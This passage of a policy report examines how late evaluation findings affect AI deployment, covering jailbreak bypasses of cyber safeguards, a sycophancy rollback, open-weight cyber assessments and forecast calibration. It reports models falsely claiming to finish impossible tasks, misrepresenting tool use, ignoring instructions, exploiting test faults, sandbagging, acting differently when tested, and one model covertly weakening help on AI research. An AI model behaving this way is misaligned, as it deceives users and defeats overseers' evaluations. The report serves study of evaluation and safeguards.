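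This is mildly encouraging for Fable 5, because Anthropic also trained a classifier. But the study is two years old, and a prepared set of variants is easier to defend against than an attacker who can keep adjusting to the repaired filter. Harmless and harmful requests are also unusually hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, because a defender and an attacker may both want to find the same flaw.

*Rapid Response* also assumes that somebody has noticed the attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial service and a second system that monitors live traffic for new kinds of bypass and for harmful topics the filter doesn't yet cover. Once the system confirms a failure, three AI agents work on an updated filter. The researchers tested this on six threats that surfaced while the system was running, three of each type. They warn that the usual benchmarks for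 filters are largely fixed, so a filter can score well on them and still miss newer attacks. A developer that retests a repair should therefore include attacks found since the last test.

### A repair that AISI couldn't verify

AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that it then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI tried to check them, but the version it received had a configuration fault, and OpenAI launched the model without AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked.

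OpenAI also had results from separate tests by outside experts, in which the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber bypass that those experts had found and confirmed. This shows that OpenAI could repair known faults, but not that its repair for AISI's bypass worked. The filters also had to catch more than before, because GPT-5.5 itself followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time on difficult test cases drawn from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. Some of these errors may have been needless refusals, since the cases included legitimate requests.

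AISI might have settled the matter with a working copy of the final version and perhaps another day. Earlier outside testing suggests why such a retest is easy to miss. Evaluators often get about a week, and a repair made near the end leaves no time for a second test. OpenAI could also have arranged a retest soon after launch, when it could still change the safeguards. The card says only that OpenAI "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards".

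### When a bypass justifies action

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 after AISI had found a universal jailbreak, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 over a bypass it considered narrow. Two possible reasons for the difference are that OpenAI had at least attempted a repair before launch, and that Fable 5 has a more capable model behind its safeguards, which would make a full bypass more dangerous. But developers and governments had no agreed way to compare the two findings.

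Anthropic has since published a draft scale that scores the severity of a bypass on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools, including weaker AI models | The bypass greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
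| Ease of weaponisation | A working attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it.

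The Amazon finding would probably get level 0 if Anthropic's account of the facts is right, but it would score highly for capability gain and breadth if the officials' account is right. The two sides could use the same scale and still disagree, but they would know which tests to run. They could give weaker models the same tasks, as Anthropic did, and also try the bypass on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

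On this scale, severity also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Bypassing a model's safeguards at that time and using it to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. Today the same bypass would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A late finding can therefore become less serious as other tools catch up, but it can also become more serious if the method spreads, because it then scores higher on discoverability.

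Developers who score bypasses of their own models have an interest in finding a low capability gain. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this work instead. They would reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other developers' models and judge its severity on four slightly different criteria, including whether it works only in a single exchange or also over long tasks. The government's response would depend on the result, ranging from asking for a patch, to limiting access to people with a verified identity, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets secure their systems, which would be useful even if the developer couldn't repair the model quickly. Anthropic promises to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms a bypass in the most severe class.

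### The rollback of a GPT-4o update

Anthropic's scale would not help with a fault that occurs without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

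OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which eased much of the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI could act this quickly because it had an older version with a known record ready and didn't need to develop a fix. In terms of the earlier worked example, the patch was easy and nearly all of the expected use was still to come, so a result two days late lost little of its value. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores from before and after the rollback, so outsiders can't measure the improvement.

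OpenAI had some warning before the launch. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. It released the update on the basis of the positive results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

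The user trial was poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery, because people often like being flattered. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch, and both could favour a model that pleased people too much.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try updates before release.

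Soon after launching Fable 5, Anthropic also agreed to change a safeguard it had deliberately designed. The system card disclosed that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) noted on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had promised to make the safeguard visible after an outcry. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Readers could object within two days because the system card disclosing the policy was available at launch.

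### A finding with no recorded repair

The GPT-5.5 card also reports a finding by Apollo that led to no visible change. Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task. In 29% of samples, the model falsely said it had finished, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's account of Apollo's tests doesn't mention a repair or a plan for one, though OpenAI had promised a year earlier to consider deception as a reason to block a launch.

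OpenAI may have had good reasons to go ahead. Apollo saw no deceptive actions in its other tests of this kind, and it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming (secretly working against the people in charge). Still, a company that uses GPT-5.5 to write software would want to know that the model is about four times as likely as its predecessor to lie about finishing an impossible task. The company could then run its own checks on the code instead of accepting the model's report.

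OpenAI could have reduced the problem later without announcing it, as developers can with any hosted model, so the lack of a visible fix doesn't prove that the company ignored the finding.

### Who can order a withdrawal

In most of these cases, the developer decided what to do. The Fable 5 suspension was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rests on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Kessler told Congress that these letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

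The rules fit model weights best, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. Rozenshtein thinks dangerous answers arguably count as controlled technology, but finds it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether the existing rules covered it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress also questioned the order, and a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the order as apparently a significant new use of export controls.

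Commerce lifted the order without resolving these doubts. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for government testing.

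Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model after the AI Office evaluates it. Article 92 allows the AI Office to start an evaluation if a provider's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. If the provider ignores the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, after hearing its case, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

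These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, 51 days after the American order, so the Commission couldn't have used them in June. Article 93 sets no deadlines, and a full evaluation followed by talks with the provider would probably take weeks. That process would give a developer more time to dispute the evidence than the 90 minutes Anthropic had, but people could keep misusing the model in the meantime. A European order might cause less disruption elsewhere, because it would apply to the EU market and a developer can block users by country much more easily than by nationality.

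### Findings that nobody records

These cases do not show that developers usually act on late findings. Four of the five findings in the table led to some action, but people write about a finding mainly when something happens as a result. If another 95 findings had led to nothing and gone unreported, the true share would be 4% instead of 80%.

Many findings have no official route to the developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security faults. After the suspension, Anthropic set up an unpaid programme for reporting cyber bypasses of Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic and report the same bypass to other companies. But the programme doesn't cover other dangers, such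 as help with biological weapons.

The cases also can't show how much harm the repairs prevented. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 in the 19 days it was offline, or how many people would have acted on GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had waited another month. Response times are easier to measure, but most of the dates come from the companies involved. A central register of reported bypasses, which CNAS's proposal would in effect create, could also record the findings that led to no action. Outsiders could then work out how often developers act, if the agencies published the totals.

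## Results that arrive before or after the weights are published

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 after launch because it hadn't published the weights. In summer 2026, two Chinese developers offered leading models as hosted services up to two weeks before publishing the weights, which left some time for results that arrived after launch to affect the weight release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 four days after a government assessment, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing.

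### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It compares the model with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
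|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write an exploit, which is code that turns a flaw into an attack.

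AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulated network was deliberately built with a route through it and had no defenders. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is weak evidence of its reliability because the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

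Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. This has limited bearing on whether to publish the weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. By publishing the weights, Moonshot mainly gave up the power to watch for misuse and ban users.

Moonshot went ahead with the release on 27 July, according to Lv's (2026) *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. TechInformed covered both the assessment and the release, and mentions no change to the model between them.

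The capability results gave Moonshot some grounds for publishing, since Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. But the evidence was thin. AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the institute planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which was too late for the results to affect the release.

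The current version of the joint assessment dates from 12 August and doesn't list what changed, so some of the figures may be newer than Moonshot's decision.

### The two-week pause for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last stage of training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026)).

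The public could still use the model during the pause. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reported that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan had access from the first day. According to eWeek, the company reserved the model's sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still unreleased.

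Z.ai released the full model's weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of "comprehensive" safety evaluation. What the evaluation covered is unclear.

The outside work that Z.ai described in most detail was a search for flaws in other people's software. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University and Tencent, had used Z.ai's models on real code since GLM-5.2. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. These findings show how useful the models can be to defenders, but not whether GLM-5.3 refuses to help attackers. Z.ai announced the totals on 14 August, so most or all of the work took place before the pause.

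Z.ai said it was adding safeguards against malicious requests and wanted to limit the model's usefulness for attacks. The *GLM-5.3* card has no results from the safety evaluation. Its scores on three cyber benchmarks, including 54.4% on ExploitBench, are identical to those Z.ai announced before the pause. Readers can't tell whether the changes made no difference to these scores or the card still describes the model as it was on 14 August.

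Outsiders published more about the safeguards after the release.

| Published | Evaluator | Days after the weights | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI | 20 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |
| 29 September | Anthropic | 32 | Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests |
| By 29 October | Irregular, a security company | At most 62 | No refusals in 13 attack scenarios; three completed at least once |
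| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 63 | More than twice its predecessor's ability to write exploits |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The third row comes from *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). The last row comes from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

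Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in making the open model look dangerous. But Irregular tested the officially released weights and also found that the safeguards gave little protection. Z.ai probably knew this before 28 August if its two weeks of evaluation included similar tests; otherwise, the evaluation left out one of the most obvious things to check.

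### Whether a short pause is a formality

Both companies published the weights on the date they had announced. In the published accounts, neither had named a score or a failure that would have led it to withhold the weights. This supports the objection that a pause of a few days is a formality, because the developer has already promised the download, its customers expect it, and there isn't enough time to do much about a bad result.

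A finding that arrives after the weights are published cannot prevent their release. A small chance of stopping a serious mistake can justify a short wait, especially when the developer loses little by waiting. Z.ai could sell hosted access throughout the pause, so it gave up much less than a developer that postpones a whole launch. Besides publishing on time or never, it could have extended the pause, retrained the model again or given software maintainers more time.

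Maintainers needed time to repair the flaws. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws when it announced GLM-5.3 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret while the affected projects repaired them. The projects would have had to repair about 170 a day to finish before 28 August. After that, anyone could download the model and look for the same flaws. Z.ai could have made the release depend on how many of the most serious flaws had a fix.

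Outsiders also need access to the weights during a pause, and enough time to test them. If Z.ai had privately given the weights to CAISI on 14 August, and CAISI had needed the same 20 days, the results would have arrived on 3 September, so a pause one week longer would have been enough. Z.ai might not have wanted to give an unreleased model to a US agency, but it could have asked an evaluator in China or another country to do similar work and publish the results.

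Withholding Kimi K3's weights would have delayed attackers' access to this level of ability by about a month at most, because GLM-5.3, which is better at writing exploits, became available for download 32 days after Kimi K3. Moonshot couldn't have known that in July, and a month could still have been useful to defenders. But if each developer assumes that a rival will soon publish something stronger, none of them has much reason to wait.

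*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious kind of exploit. That was a fair reading of the July result, but Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on ExploitBench to Kimi K3's 32%. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own.

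### Who can act once the weights are out

CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only after their developers had published the weights. The results came too late to prevent either release, but other people could still use them.

#### Defenders

For each ExploitBench task, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. A high score therefore means that a model can use a published patch to work out how to attack computers that haven't installed it yet. An IT department can respond by installing browser updates sooner, without knowing which model an attacker will use.

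Pogorelec's account of the Irregular tests describes how GLM-5.3 started from one compromised application, found other routes through the simulated network, coordinated several machines and automated remote desktop sessions. A company that can't fix everything at once could use these details, but not a bare score of three scenarios out of 13, to decide what to do first. It could start by restricting which machines can reach each other and by monitoring remote desktop use.

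Defenders can also use the models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. A finding that an open model refuses few requests can therefore give a security team a reason to adopt it.

#### Buyers

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference depends largely on the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI programming test that developers can't train for as easily, the scores were 44% and 78%.

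CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A buyer with simple tasks might reasonably choose V4 Pro despite its lower scores.

The GLM-5.2 results most useful to buyers concern prompt injection. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks tailored to each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the US models. A company could take this as a reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to another open model, but not as a reason to let it read untrusted email without further protection.

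Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had explicitly told it not to. Irregular advises buyers to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

Even a late result about a downloadable model stays accurate for people who use the tested version unmodified, because the developer can't change their copies as it can change a hosted model. But many people use altered copies. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, which may behave differently from the version that Irregular tested.

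#### Hosting companies

Some open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model. The host can learn from a finding like Anthropic's about GLM-5.3 that it should not rely on the model's own refusals.

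The licence can also give the developer some influence over hosts. Z.ai requires a security review before a company with annual revenue above $10 billion can sell access to GLM-5.3, and noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai decides what the review involves. Z.ai could therefore use findings from September or October to set the conditions. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies but not smaller hosts, and a criminal who runs a private copy is unlikely to follow the licence. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

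### How soon open models catch up

Governments can use results on open models to estimate when an ability now found only in closed models will become available without safeguards. AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then compared their release dates. It estimated that the best recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI made similar comparisons across several subjects.

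| Open model | Tests | Closest closed model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
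| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer tests of that kind. Other testers have found even smaller gaps. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post by a security researcher, reports that the open GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the researcher's team had already found. These included one that let attackers take over accounts at a large American bank. This is one team's private test, but it is a reason not to treat four months as a guaranteed minimum.

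AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic soon found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests, which partly answered the question (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). GLM-5.3's weights appeared between four and five months after Mythos Preview, near the short end of AISI's range.

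This makes results on closed models the more useful warning. A hospital might need six months to replace its outdated systems. If it had started when Mythos Preview came out, it would have finished in October, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 release. If it had waited for CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, it would finish in March 2027.

The estimates compare models' capabilities, not how much of those capabilities attackers can use. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models without their filters, which the public can't switch off. An attacker who can't get past those filters gains more from an open model than the comparison suggests.

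### What fixed computing limits can miss

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money than a fixed number of tokens. At the developers' listed prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

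If a model succeeded in 3% of independent runs, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 71 attempts. A test with ten runs would most likely record no successes. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the extra runs would help less than this calculation implies.

Time limits can have a similar effect. The *GLM-5.3* card gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, with limits of two and six hours. Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks within two hours and 70 within six, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 and 130. Z.ai assumed that Kimi K3 writes 40 tokens a second and GLM-5.3 writes 115, so Kimi K3 could write about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two. Kimi K3 solved about a third as many tasks as GLM-5.3 when both had two hours, but two thirds as many when Kimi K3 had six hours and GLM-5.3 had two.

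AISI accepts that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't try to tune the tests to them. Such tuning can matter, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt Z.ai supplied. People who download the weights can go further and train the model for a particular kind of attack.

The criticism has limits, however, because each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the allowance on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks. More computing also doesn't always close a gap in ability. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But AISI raised the token limit equally for every model, so the result doesn't show how the models would compare on equal dollar budgets. Evaluators could report success at several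 levels of spending to show defenders how much an attack is likely to cost.

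## What late results teach about the next model

A developer can learn from a late result even after replacing the model. The developer can compare what its tests predicted with what happened in use, and so see how much to trust the same tests next time. Forecasters call this calibration, and OpenAI's published figures suggest that doing it well takes comparisons from more than one earlier model.

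### How calibration works

Before release, the developer records how often it expects a certain fault to occur and settles on a method for counting it, usually a set of instructions for a second AI model that grades conversations. After release, it applies the same method to a random sample of real conversations and divides the observed rate by the predicted rate. If the cause of the forecast error is likely to persist, it multiplies its forecast for the next model by that ratio.

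Suppose tests predict a fault in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, but it occurs in 4 of every 10,000 once the model is in use. When the same tests predict a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 for the next model, the developer multiplies by four and gets 2 in 10,000. The correction puts the model over the developer's release limit of 1 in 10,000, which it would otherwise have met.

The developer should first check that the error is real. If it tested only 10,000 conversations and found the fault once, the true rate could have been as high as 5 in 10,000, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 in use would not be very surprising. If it tested a million conversations and found the fault 100 times, chance can't explain the difference, but a new grader could. Wrongly flagging 3 harmless conversations in 10,000 would produce the whole gap.

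The developer can apply the same fourfold correction to the next model's test result if the test misses faults for the same reason. For example, the fault might appear mainly in long conversations, while the tests stop after the first answer. If the developer reuses these tests and people use the new model in much the same way, the tests will probably miss a similar share of the faults.

A developer that corrects a test's predictions by multiplying them by four should stop if it has since repaired the test. With longer test conversations, for example, the test might predict the true rate of 2 in 10,000, and the correction would raise that to 8 in 10,000. The developer also learns little from the correction about a different fault, or about a model with new tools that people use for different work.

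### OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this kind of forecasting at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real answers.

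According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. OpenAI calls the forecasts for GPT-5.4 pre-registered, which slightly overstates what the team did. The team registered them before the release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

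Based on the published rates, the table shows whether the error on one model would have helped forecast the next. All figures are per 100,000 answers. The last column is the GPT-5.4 forecast multiplied by the error on GPT-5.2.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5.2 forecast | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.2 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 70.0 |
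| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 63.9 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 216.1 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 16.2 |

The correction works for harassment, where the forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The test probably missed about the same share of harassment each time.

The fourfold error actually occurred for violent wrongdoing. The forecast for GPT-5.2 was four times too low, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was exactly right, so correcting for the earlier error would have made it four times too high. Across all nine kinds of disallowed content with published rates, correcting for the GPT-5.2 error would have improved the forecast for harassment and made the other eight worse. Correcting by the geometric mean of the errors on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would have improved four of the nine. A developer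 with only one or two comparisons should therefore probably widen its forecast instead of shifting it. In the earlier example, it would expect between 0.5 and 2 faults in 10,000 conversations.

Knowing the cause of a forecasting error helps more with the next model than knowing its size. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the test setup. This ruled out the choice of conversations as a source of error, so any remaining difference had to come from the setup. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was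 the main problem, so multiplying the next forecast by 21 would be a mistake.

A more elaborate correction also failed in some cases. For each kind of disallowed content, the team used data from three earlier models to fit a formula that converted failure rates on a set of difficult prompts into real rates. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula predicted a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. All three earlier models had failed on at least 7% of these prompts, so the formula was fitted without any data on lower scores.

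The team also tried assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use as often as GPT-5.2 had. Over all 20 behaviours, their simulation did no better than this assumption on the main measure they had registered, but it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The previous model's rate in use is therefore a strong starting point for a forecast, and a developer can only get it after releasing that model.

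Late results can still arrive before the next model is released. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release, while Anthropic's Opus models, for example, have come out about 60 days apart. But the date of measurement matters, because rates often changed more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may partly explain this.

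### Why early tests can mislead

Limits on computing during evaluations distort trends as well as single scores. AISI found that raising these limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. A correction based on an old model may therefore be too small for a new one. Suppose that ten times more computing raises an old model's score from 20% to 25%, but a newer model's score from 30% to 60%. A developer that measured the effect only on the old model, and assumed the same proportional gain, would expect the new one to reach about 38%.

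Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
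|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend in earlier models' abilities and partly because of other scores from OpenAI. So when its test of the new model failed, METR relied heavily on results from older models.

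Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines this differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. But if test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

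An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently when conditions look like a test. If half of the conditions do, a model that behaves well in all of those and none of the others gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both kinds. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ask which claims a test can still support. If a model completes an attack in a test, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. The result gives weaker support to a claim about how often the model would attack in real use, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false.

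Anthropic searched a model's internal activity for signs that it recognized it was being tested. They appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

Applying a correction worked out for an old model to a new model's test results is especially risky when models can recognise tests. Suppose a model has a fault in 4 of 10,000 conversations when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 75% of tests, the measured rate is 1 in 10,000. Its successor has the same fault but recognises 95% of tests, so the measured rate falls to 0.2 in 10,000. The developer multiplies this by four, which was the right correction for the first model, and expects a rate of 0.8 in 10,000, though the real rate is still 4. It also wrongly concludes that the fault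 is five times rarer in the new model.

METR found Sol's cheating fairly overt, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

A model can also get a low capability score by performing below its ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported such a case two months after Astra's release. Evaluators who had used Astra's scores as a reference for other models then had a reason to recheck them.

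### Tests that look like real use

Models have much more trouble recognizing tests built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real users or from tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those simulated from real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. It seems to have recognized the conventional tests by clues in their format, such as exam-style questions.

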